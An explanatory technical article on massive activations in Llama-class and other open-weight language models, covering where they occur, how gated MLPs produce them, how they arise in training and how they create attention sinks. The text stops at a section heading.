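# Massive activations in Llama-class models and the problems they cause for circuit analysis

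## What are massive activations, and which models have them?

Massive activations are a few numbers inside a language model that are at least a thousand times larger than those around them. They occur in most families of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), including Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Falcon. In most of these models, they appear in the same few places whatever the text is about, and their values barely change between inputs. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named them and introduced the working definition that later studies have mostly kept.

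Massive activations occur in the residual stream, the set of vectors that nearly every method for studying a language model's internals reads, edits or decomposes.

### The residual stream and its normalization

A transformer, the architecture behind all the models discussed here, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each one. In LLaMA2-7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter model of 2023, that vector has 4,096 coordinates. A stack of 32 layers then works on the vectors, and each layer contains two blocks. The attention block carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The MLP block, also known as the feed-forward block, works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives; it computes an update and adds it on. The vector that builds up in this way at each token position is the residual stream.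 With $h_1$ for the starting vector and $F_j$ for the $j$-th block,

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i)) = h_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{Norm}(h_j)).$$

Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so a huge value from an early block stays in the stream through every later layer unless another block adds roughly the same value with the opposite sign.

"Norm" stands for a rescaling step: each block reads a rescaled copy of the stream, never the stream itself. Two versions are common. LayerNorm, which GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-2 use, takes a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates and computes

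$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma} + b_i, \qquad \mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2}.$$

RMSNorm, the choice in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, drops the mean and the bias:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

The gains $g_i$ and biases $b_i$ are learned, one of each per coordinate, and stay fixed after training. A linear map follows every RMSNorm, so one can multiply the gains into that map's weights and leave them out of the formula, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) does. Even then, a coordinate's effect on the next block depends on its gain as well as its size in the raw stream.

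Both LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide the whole vector by a single number that depends on squared values, so a few extreme activations can dominate it. The two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B have magnitudes of about 2,622 and 1,547, which are enough to bring the RMS of a 4,096-coordinate vector to about 48. After the division, and before the gains are applied, the larger one is 55, while a typical coordinate of 0.2 has shrunk to 0.004, so the rest of the token's vector is nearly absent from the next block's input. LayerNorm would have almost the same effect as RMSNorm here, because the two values have opposite signs and shift the mean by only about 0.26, which is negligible next to 2,622.

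Interpretability researchers study these vectors with a small set of tools. Circuit analysis tries to identify which attention heads (the parallel sub-units of an attention block) and MLP blocks carry out a given behaviour, and how they pass information to one another. Direct logit attribution splits a logit, the score the model assigns to a candidate next token, into the contributions that each component writes directly to the final residual stream. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run and measures the change in the output. Ablation replaces the activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that learns to reconstruct activations from a few active directions out of a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction represents something a person can recognize. All of these methods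 use the vectors unmodified, including any coordinates with extreme values.

### The definition and the first measurements

Sun, Chen and colleagues count an activation, meaning a single value in the residual stream after some layer, as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least, or around, 1,000 times the median magnitude in the stream at that layer. They call this definition loose, and the word "around" does make it so. In practice the gap is usually too wide for the exact threshold to matter. Their measurements for three models, each at one layer:

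| Model | Largest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th | 100th | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 157 | 45.7 | 10.6 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 47.1 | 43.5 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,014.5 | 467.8 | 302.8 | 182.8 | 90.8 | 0.3 |

The drop in activation size is clearest in LLaMA2-13B, where the second-largest value is 781 and the third-largest is 51. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations per layer, of which at most four are massive. These four occur in two coordinates at each of two tokens. The largest value is 1.69 times the second-largest, and the third is 1.68 times the fourth, as one would expect if the second token carried a smaller copy of the first token's pattern. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also list as a regularity of massive activations that the affected coordinates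 rise together in almost fixed proportion.

The values are also nearly constant across inputs. Over 100 text sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second averages −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest averages −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, just over one percent of its size. By contrast, values at an ordinary position in LLaMA2-7B average 0.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so their size comes almost entirely from variation across inputs. A massive activation therefore carries almost no information about the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe it as a fixed bias, but LLaMA2-7B still depends on it, and its predictions collapse when they set four such values to zero.

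Quantization researchers, who study how to store models in low-precision numbers, use the term "outlier features" for coordinates that are moderately large at many tokens. These differ from massive activations, and in LLaMA2-7B and 13B the two occur in entirely different coordinates.

### Which coordinates, layers and tokens

The affected coordinates depend on the trained model, not the input text. Later work has added to the list. In particular, *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) identifies the top three coordinates in Llama-3-8B, GPT-2 small and Pythia-410m. For the tokens in Llama-3-8B, the table draws on *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024).

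| Model | Coordinates | Tokens that carry them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | first token; first full stop or newline | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | first token only | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | 2070 | first token (disputed), delimiters, some weak words | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | first token (disputed), delimiters, words such as "and" and "of" | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
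| Llama-3-8B | 788, 1384, 4062 | first token; BOS token anywhere | Li; Oh and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small | 447, 378, 138 | first token only | Li; Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Pythia-410m | 130, 357, 966 | BOS token, in runs that begin with one | Li |

Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have massive activations at coordinate 2070, and Sun, Chen and colleagues take this as a hint that Mixtral's makers started from Mistral's weights. Oh and colleagues print a different list for Llama-3-8B, beginning 2427, 198, 6412. Those numbers can be mistaken for residual stream coordinates, but they index rows of the weight matrices inside an MLP block. The residual stream of Llama-3-8B has only 4,096 coordinates, so 6412 could not be one of them.

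Massive activations typically rise suddenly, stay on a long plateau across layers, and then fall suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B they first appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32; in LLaMA2-13B they first appear in layer 4 of 40. Sun, Canziani and colleagues count blocks instead of layers, with two blocks per layer. In Qwen3-8B, they find the rise at block 14 of 72, which is the MLP block of layer 7, and the fall at blocks 70 and 72. In Qwen2.5-7B the rise happens in two steps, in the MLP blocks of layers 4 and 5 of 28. The plateau covers most of the depth in all of these models, so a researcher who picks a middle layer to study will be working inside it.

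Not every model family follows this pattern. Oh and colleagues observe that in Gemma 2 the values keep growing from layer to layer and then decline. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) see the same steady growth in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma 3. They suspect it occurs because these models normalize each block's output as well as its input, but they did not test this.

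The tokens vary more from model to model than the coordinates or layers do. A token whose residual stream carries massive activations is a spike token, in the terminology of Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Sun, Chen and colleagues ran each model on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens and sorted the models into three classes:

- Only the first token is a spike token in LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2. Any word will do, so long as it comes first.
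- LLaMA2-7B and its chat version have the first token and also the first "strong" delimiter, a full stop or a newline.
- LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 have the first token, delimiters including commas, and certain words of little meaning: "and", "from", "of", or the number "2" in some contexts such as dates.

In Mixtral, the tokens with massive activations mostly appear early in a long sequence. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, leaves the values and positions of these activations largely unchanged, although in Mixtral the newline token no longer has them.

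The classes are a reasonable first guess, with exceptions. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B at words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold", which are neither delimiters nor words with little meaning. A filter that drops the first token and the punctuation would miss them.

### What the BOS token changes

Many tokenizers can place a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of every input. Sun, Chen and colleagues switched it off for their main experiments, so the three classes above describe models running without it. Owen and colleagues object that most models are not meant to run this way. The objection is fair, and including the token completely changes the answer for some models.

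When Sun, Chen and colleagues added a BOS token, the massive activations stayed in the same positions in LLaMA2-7B and 13B, but some moved to the BOS token in Mixtral. Oh and colleagues varied the position of the BOS token in a short input beginning with "Summer". In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appeared at the first position, whether it held "Summer" or the BOS token, and at the first full stop. A BOS token in the middle of the text, after that full stop, had none. In Llama-3-8B, massive activations appeared both at the first position and at the BOS token, wherever it was placed.

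Findings on Mistral-7B conflict. Without a BOS token, Oh and colleagues found massive activations only at the first full stop, not at the first token, contrary to the earlier classification. When they put a BOS token in front, the full stop no longer had them. They report the same behaviour for Mixtral. Both groups used version 0.1 of Mistral-7B, so different weights cannot explain the disagreement. The evidence for massive activations at the first token comes from long sequences and the evidence against them from a short example, so without a BOS token the only safe course is to check one's own inputs. Adding a BOS token avoids the problem, because every family that Oh and colleagues tested then has massive activations at the first position.

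Owen and colleagues made the widest comparison, running 18 models with and without the BOS token. Fourteen show massive activations in both conditions, including the three Gemma 3 models, where the activations are much smaller without the token. Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B show them only when the BOS token is present. OLMo-2-7B is the only model that shows none in either condition.

It would be tempting to conclude that one can get rid of massive activations in Gemma 2 by leaving out a token. The perplexities of Owen and colleagues rule that out. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better), and on the WikiText dataset it behaves as follows:

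| Model | With BOS | Without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 5.12 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | about 311,000,000 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 57.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 122.60 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 14.35 |

Removing the BOS token damages the Gemma models but not LLaMA-2-7B. A circuit found in a Gemma model run without the token may therefore have little to do with the model that people use. This comparison cannot show whether the missing massive activations cause the damage or whether both result from an input unlike anything in training.

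### Measurements on newer models

Most of the figures so far are for models from 2023 and 2024. The best source for more recent models is *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026). They ran 24 checkpoints from eight families on the same 5,000 text samples, about 19.5 million tokens in all. By their count, 20 of the 24 have massive activations. In 22 of the 24, the largest value anywhere in the network is in the residual stream. The table lists some of their newer checkpoints; the ratio is the first number divided by the second.

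| Model | Largest value | Median at the same token | Ratio | Massive activations, by their count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8,256 | 3.23 | 2,560 | yes |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14,208 | 4.19 | 3,390 | yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,630 | yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | 2,620 | yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,850 | yes |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 2.20 | 55 | no |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 | no |
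| Qwen3.5-27B | 167 | 0.225 | 742 | yes |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.719 | 184 | no |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 245,760 | 86.5 | 2,840 | yes |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 | yes |
| Ling-mini (20T checkpoint) | 10,240 | 1.32 | 7,760 | yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,240 | yes |

The yes-or-no column can be misleading, because a checkpoint counts as a yes if any coordinate at any token in any layer meets both thresholds. Qwen3.5-27B counts as a yes with a ratio of 742, and so does the older Gemma-2-2B, whose largest value of 2,992 is only 59 times the median at its token. In both cases, a coordinate at some other token presumably met both thresholds.

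Qwen2.5-1.5B, the fourth model to fail, has the opposite problem. Its largest value is 7,968, but the median at the same token is 13.9, so the ratio is 573. Chen and colleagues take the median over the coordinates of that one token, whereas the 2024 definition takes it over all tokens at the layer. By their own figures, nine tenths of the activations at that layer are below 1.37, so the ratio to the whole layer's median would be above 5,800 and the model would pass easily. For circuit analysis the failure is a technicality, because the residual stream still contains a value near 8,000.

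The three Qwen3.5 models that fail are different because their extreme values are small. Even Qwen3.5-27B, which nominally passes, peaks at 167, compared with 35,328 for Qwen3-32B. At the other extreme, Gemma 3's activations exceed the range of float16, a common 16-bit number format with a maximum near 65,500, so Owen and colleagues had to run the Gemma 3 models in 32-bit precision.

Model size also doesn't predict much across families. The peak rises with parameter count among the dense Qwen3 models, but in Gemma 2 it falls from 2,992 at 2B to 1,656 at 9B, then rises to 157,696 at 27B. Chen and colleagues also find peaks 14 to 23 times lower in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs, than in dense models of similar scale. The gap is largest between Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B. An exception is gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model with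 a peak of 43,008. Training time also has some effect. The peak in the Ling-mini checkpoints rises from 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that massive activations in Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 occur at every token and grow with model size within each family. This conflicts with the view that they occur at only a few special tokens. The conflict may be partly about terminology, since a coordinate that is large at every token is closer to an outlier feature than to a massive activation in the 2024 sense. A model can also have both. In Gemma-2-27B without a BOS token, Oh and colleagues saw large values in certain coordinates at all tokens. When they added a BOS token, the value at its position rose to more than ten times those at the others. In such a model,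 leaving out the first position removes the largest value but leaves the coordinate large at every other token. It is therefore worth plotting the largest coordinates token by token before relying on this filter in Qwen 2.5 or Gemma 3.

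## How does a model produce them?

In LLaMA2-7B, two of the model's 64 blocks are almost entirely responsible for creating and removing massive activations. The first token's values start no larger than its neighbours' and are still unremarkable after three blocks. Block 4, the MLP of the second layer, then writes values in the thousands into two coordinates. The next 57 blocks also write to those coordinates, but their contributions are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the values already there. Block 62, the MLP of layer 31, writes nearly the same values with the opposite sign, which returns the token to an ordinary scale. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call a block that adds the extreme values a step-up block and one that cancels them a step-down block.

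Removal is less uniform than arrival. In the table, odd block numbers are attention blocks and even ones are MLPs.

| Model | Blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Every step-up block is an MLP. Attention blocks help remove the massive activations in four of these five models, and in Qwen3-14B an attention block removes them alone. In Llama-3-8B they are not removed until block 64, the last one. An explanation based on MLPs therefore accounts for the appearance of massive activations better than for their removal.

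### How a gated MLP amplifies one direction

The MLP in Llama, Mistral and Qwen is of a type called SwiGLU. For a normalized input $h$ it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each turn $h$ into a longer vector, with 11,008 entries in LLaMA2-7B. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the products back to the residual stream's coordinates. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so it works as a gate on each entry, or hidden unit.

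Take hidden unit $i$, and let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be its rows in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. If the gate is wide open, SiLU returns roughly its input and the unit's value is $(g_i^\top h)(u_i^\top h)$. This is a product of two linear functions of the same vector, so doubling $h$ along the right direction quadruples it. With $D_{ki}$ for the weight from unit $i$ to output coordinate $k$, the output is

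$$y_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i^\top h)(u_i^\top h) = h^\top U_k h, \qquad U_k=\sum_i D_{ki}\,g_i u_i^\top.$$

Only the symmetric part of $U_k$, $S_k=\tfrac12(U_k+U_k^\top)$, affects the result. For the coordinates that carry massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues find that one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of $S_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the others; ordinary coordinates have no such eigenvalue. Let $s$ be the matching unit eigenvector and $\theta$ the angle between $s$ and $h$. RMSNorm gives $h$ a squared length of $d$ (the gains are part of the weights here), so

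$$y_k \approx \lambda_k (s^\top h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta.$$

The square separates spike tokens from the rest. Suppose $d=4096$, one token has a cosine of 0.5 with $s$, and another has a cosine of 0.02. The outputs are then $1{,}024\lambda_k$ and about $1.6\lambda_k$, a ratio of 625. A linear projection onto the same direction would give a ratio of only 25.

The affected coordinates also share nearly the same trigger direction $s$, so they rise together, and their ratios depend only on the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, whatever the token. The simplest mechanism is a single hidden unit whose gate and up rows point the same way and whose down weights are large for several coordinates. Sun, Canziani and colleagues find roughly this arrangement in the weights, where a few abnormally large entries in $W_{\text{down}}$ are attached to hidden units with nearly parallel gate and up rows.

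Two earlier groups had found parts of the same structure. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu and colleagues used the name "super weights" for individual entries of $W_{\text{down}}$ that induce massive activations. Deleting them can ruin a model's output. The "massive weights" of Oh and colleagues are on the other side of the hidden unit, in the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that feed it. Disturbing those rows also makes performance collapse, as expected if both sets of weights belong to the same amplifier.

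Models can produce massive activations without a gated MLP. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style 7B models from scratch on 100 billion tokens and changed only the MLP. The largest activation reached 3,818 with SwiGLU, 3,369 with the older ungated GeLU design, 688 with a single linear layer, and 637 with extra attention blocks in place of all MLPs. In the linear and attention-only models, the values built up over several layers instead of in one jump. SwiGLU makes the amplification efficient, but something else in training causes the model to develop a large value at the first token.

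### One direction or one channel?

The derivation assumes that SiLU is close to the identity for a spike token. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked this in six models by comparing the vector $W_{\text{gate}}h$ at the first token before and after SiLU. If SiLU were the identity, the cosine between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1. They judge that only LLaMA2-7B comes close. They propose instead that one coordinate of the MLP's input, the gating channel, controls the jump.

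| Model | Layer | Gating channel | Sign | Main hidden units | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2 | 310 | + | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | + | 1417 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 717 | + | 2427, 198 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | − | 0, 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | − | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
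| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | − | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The sign column shows whether the channel must be extremely positive or extremely negative. In one LLaMA-3.2-1B example, channel 894 was 8.8 at the first token and between about −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four tokens. No other channel reached 2 at the first token.

The objection is right about the Qwen models, but it does less damage than the table suggests. The cosine and length ratio cover thousands of hidden units, and the quadratic formula needs SiLU to be near the identity only at the few units that feed the extreme coordinates. The theorem of Mao and colleagues in fact leads back to a quadratic. They fix every input coordinate except channel $c$, let its value $x$ grow, and obtain

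$$y \approx x^2 \sum_{j:\,G_{jc}>0} G_{jc}\,V_{jc}\,w_j,$$

where $G$ and $V$ are the gate and up matrices and $w_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. This is the earlier formula with the closed units left out of the sum and the trigger direction lying along one axis. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, hidden unit 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the squared coefficients once each column has been scaled to unit length, so the output is practically a copy of one column of $W_{\text{down}}$. The hidden units also match earlier work. Units 2427 and 198, which dominate in DeepSeek's descendant of Llama-3.1-8B, are the first two in the list that Oh and colleagues printed for Llama-3-8B.

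The two accounts differ on signs. $(s^\top h)^2$ is the same for $h$ and $-h$, so a purely quadratic amplifier would respond equally to both. But when Mao and colleagues fixed channel 894 of the first token, the massive activations appeared at +25 and not at −25. SiLU closes the gate for negative inputs, so the amplifier is quadratic in only one direction.

The evidence that a single channel controls massive activations is mixed. Mao and colleagues filled the MLP's input with random heavy-tailed numbers. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest number into channel 894, but not when they moved it into channel 0 or 1742. A large value in channel 894 is therefore enough to produce them, but it is much less clear whether one is necessary. In natural sentences, the researchers overwrote the channel at the first token and measured the share of attention that the token received in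 the next layer. That share stayed near 0.89 for every value down to −2.5 and fell to about 0.46 only below −7.5. Ordinary tokens normally have values near zero in this channel, so the other channels in the first token's vector must also contribute substantially to the attention it receives.

A direct comparison is possible in LLaMA2-7B, which both groups studied. This would mean setting channel 310 of the first token to an ordinary value, changing nothing else and measuring the massive activations. If they nearly vanish, a single channel controls them, whereas if they shrink but stay large, the trigger direction is spread over many coordinates. The attention share is a poor substitute because even a much smaller spike can dominate the token's normalized vector.

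*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger role to the normalization step just before the MLP. In Qwen3-4B, the learned gains of RMSNorm magnify the first token about as much as other tokens until layer 7, where they suddenly magnify it far more. When the researchers removed that RMSNorm, the massive activations remained but were smaller. When they removed the layer's MLP instead, large values still emerged in the intermediate layers but faded in deeper ones. This makes the MLP the main source of the massive activations, while the gains enlarge them. It also fits the amplifier account, which counts the gains as part of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. A large gain on one coordinate could explain why a gating channel stands out, but neither group has tested this.

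The reported locations mostly agree as well. Shi and colleagues place the jump at layer 7 in Qwen3-8B and layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, in line with the step-up blocks of Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, since Shi and colleagues place the jump at layer 6 in the base model and layer 7 in the instruction-tuned version, while Mao and colleagues find it at layer 2 in a model descended from Llama-3.1-8B.

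### What marks out the first token

Something must still move the first token into the amplifier's trigger direction, whatever the word is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested each vocabulary item at the first position. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 items became spike tokens, and the share was at least 98.4% in all seven models they tested. The same items rarely became spike tokens at other positions. The exceptions were mainly rare characters from low-resource scripts, whose embeddings had hardly changed from their initial values.

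The first token differs from the others because of the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. A BOS token cannot be the general explanation, because Qwen models do not use one. An attention head gives each visible position $i$ a weight $p_i$, with the weights summing to one, and outputs the weighted average $\sum_i p_i v_i$ of their value vectors. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight is always 1 and its output is its own value vector. For this token, the whole attention block therefore reduces to the same linear map in every text, and that map moves the token towards the trigger direction. Every other token receives a mixture of value vectors that depends on its context.

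Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, use a simple model to show how mixing weakens the signal. They assume that value vectors have length 1 and share a common component $\alpha$ along one axis, while the remainder of each vector points in a random direction at right angles to it. The expected squared length of the attention output is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_i p_i v_i\Big\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2.$$

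At the first position, $\sum_i p_i^2$ is 1, so the output keeps its full length. When attention is spread evenly over $n$ tokens, the sum is $1/n$ and the random parts largely cancel. Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token follow this pattern, with the length of the first attention block's output falling from 0.87 at the first position to 0.82 at the second, 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the sixty-fifth.

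Length is a weak cue, however. In Llama-3.2-1B the first two positions have lengths of 1.04 and 1.03, so an MLP can barely use length to tell them apart. Direction probably matters more. By the end of the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the first-position vectors from 1,024 different texts point in almost exactly the same direction. That timing is further evidence against placing this model's jump at layer 6.

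Interventions give stronger evidence for the mask's role than these correlations do. Peng and colleagues cite *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), which reports that a token in the middle of a text becomes an attention sink (a token that draws much of the attention whatever its meaning) when researchers block it from attending to earlier tokens. Increasing the variance of a token's attention output has the same effect, but scaling up its vector does not.

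Delimiters can reach the trigger direction in a similar way. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the embeddings of full stops and newlines are nearly parallel to the gains of the early RMSNorm steps, so these tokens are unusually large after normalization. Many heads at those positions then attend mostly to the token itself, almost as they do at the first token. This explains why delimiters can produce massive activations, but not why LLaMA2-7B produces them only at the first delimiter.

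A model can also learn to recognize the BOS embedding directly. Peng and colleagues measured the percentage of heads in which the first position receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average, with and without BOS:

| Model | With BOS, all layers | Without BOS, all layers | Without BOS, from the third layer on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.69 | 89.40 | 95.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.32 | 79.49 | 90.85 |
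| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 87.45 | 1.87 | 1.92 |

The Llama models lose the effect only in their first two layers and then recover it from position alone. Mistral-7B loses it almost everywhere. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention, in which later tokens can no longer attend to the start of a long text, so marking the first position is of little use during training. They did not train models to test this explanation. In the earlier disagreement about Mistral, their measurement supports Oh and colleagues, who found no massive activations at an ordinary first token, although both results come from short inputs.

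### How they arise during training

Massive activations are absent from a newly initialized model and grow during pretraining. The most detailed record comes from Pythia, a family of models released with checkpoints from throughout training. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tracked the ratio of the largest to the median activation in 188 layers across the family. They fitted each layer's history with a curve of five parameters,

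$$r(t)=A\,e^{-cx}\ln x+K, \qquad x=\gamma t+t_0,$$

where $t$ is the training step. The logarithm produces a fast early rise and the exponential a later decline, with the turning point where $x\ln x = 1/c$. If $c$ is small enough, training ends before the turn and the ratio only rises. The mean $R^2$ was 0.984, so the curve describes the histories very well, but it does not say what causes the turn.

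McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, attribute the change from rising to falling activations to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. They trained small models of 51 million parameters, then continued training one from a checkpoint where activations were near their peak. The median activation at the spike token kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under the usual declining schedule. The evidence is clearer for the median than for the massive activation itself, which levelled off instead of falling when the learning rate was constant.

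The peak also came earlier as weight decay $\lambda$ increased, in proportion to $\ln\lambda$. Its height scaled roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so four times the decay halves the largest activation. Without decay, no peak appeared during the run. In the 7B models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the largest activation was also higher without weight decay, at 12,275 compared with 3,818 for a decay of 0.1, and the model without decay predicted text slightly worse. Doubling the training data from 100 to 200 billion tokens lowered the value to 1,848, which looks like the decline after the peak. Not every model peaks this early, since activations in the Ling-mini checkpoints were still rising between 5 and 20 trillion tokens.

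Weight decay limits the growth but doesn't explain what drives it. One proposed driver is the large gradient at the spike token, which accumulates because many later tokens attend to that position. Normalization divides the gradient passing back through it by the token's RMS, so a larger vector receives smaller corrections. When McClendon and colleagues deleted large channels one at a time, the product of gradient size and RMS stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, as expected if normalization scales gradients this way. But deleting the largest channel changed the RMS by only about 5%. They also concluded that no single channel has a special role, but it is unclear whether this holds in LLaMA2-7B, where two values supply almost all of the RMS.

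The choice of coordinates is an accident of the training run. Three runs of Pythia-410m that differ only in their random seed share none of their top three:

| Pythia-410m run | Top three coordinates |
|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

A list of coordinates from one model therefore does not predict the coordinates in a retrained copy. Within a run, the largest channels emerge early. In the default run, the eventual top three channels held the first three places from about step 4,000 of 143,000, while the fourth-largest channel later collapsed. The gap between the leading channels and the rest widened until the end of training, by which point the largest ratio between neighbours in the ranking had grown from about 1 to 17. Why some large channels survive and others collapse is still unexplained. After the optimizer's rescaling, the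 training signal that sustains the surviving channels is strong enough to outweigh weight decay, but McClendon and colleagues measured similar strengths for channels that later collapsed.

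## How do they turn a token into an attention sink?

Massive activations reach the attention heads only through the normalization step before each attention block. That step removes the size of a spike token's vector and nearly everything that distinguishes one spike token from another. The heads therefore receive almost the same few numbers for every spike token, and during training many heads learn to give most of their attention to the token with those numbers.

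### What normalization leaves of a spike token

The two massive activations at the first token of LLaMA2-7B average 2,556.8 and −1,507.0. Their squares add up to about 8.8 million. If the other 4,094 coordinates have a typical size of 0.5, their squares add only about 1,000, which is small enough to ignore:

$$\mathrm{RMS}(x)\approx\sqrt{\frac{2556.8^2+1507.0^2}{4096}}\approx 46.4.$$

Dividing by 46.4 turns the two large values into 55.1 and −32.5, and a coordinate of 0.2 into 0.004. The small coordinate's learned gain would have to be about 13,000 times the largest coordinate's gain to make the two equal.

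This step preserves only the ratio of the two large values. If both were ten times larger, the RMS would be too, and the result would still be 55.1 and −32.5. The third- and fourth-largest activations in LLaMA2-7B, 802 and 477, probably belong to the second spike token, the first full stop or newline. They give an RMS of 14.6 and normalized magnitudes of 55.0 and 32.7. The two tokens therefore enter the attention block as practically the same vector, even though their massive activations differ by a factor of three.

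Measurements agree with this arithmetic. In layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that both spike tokens had just two visibly non-zero coordinates after normalization. They found the same convergence in Phi-2, which uses LayerNorm. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B pointed in varied directions before the step-up block and had cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

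A much smaller spike, with values of 100 and −59, would have nearly the same effect, because the two coordinates would still hold about 93% of the vector's squared length. This may be why larger massive activations do not produce more sinks. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model without weight decay, its largest activation was three times the usual size, but the share of heads with a sink at the first token fell from 46.0% to 33.8%.

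### Why a fixed key attracts attention

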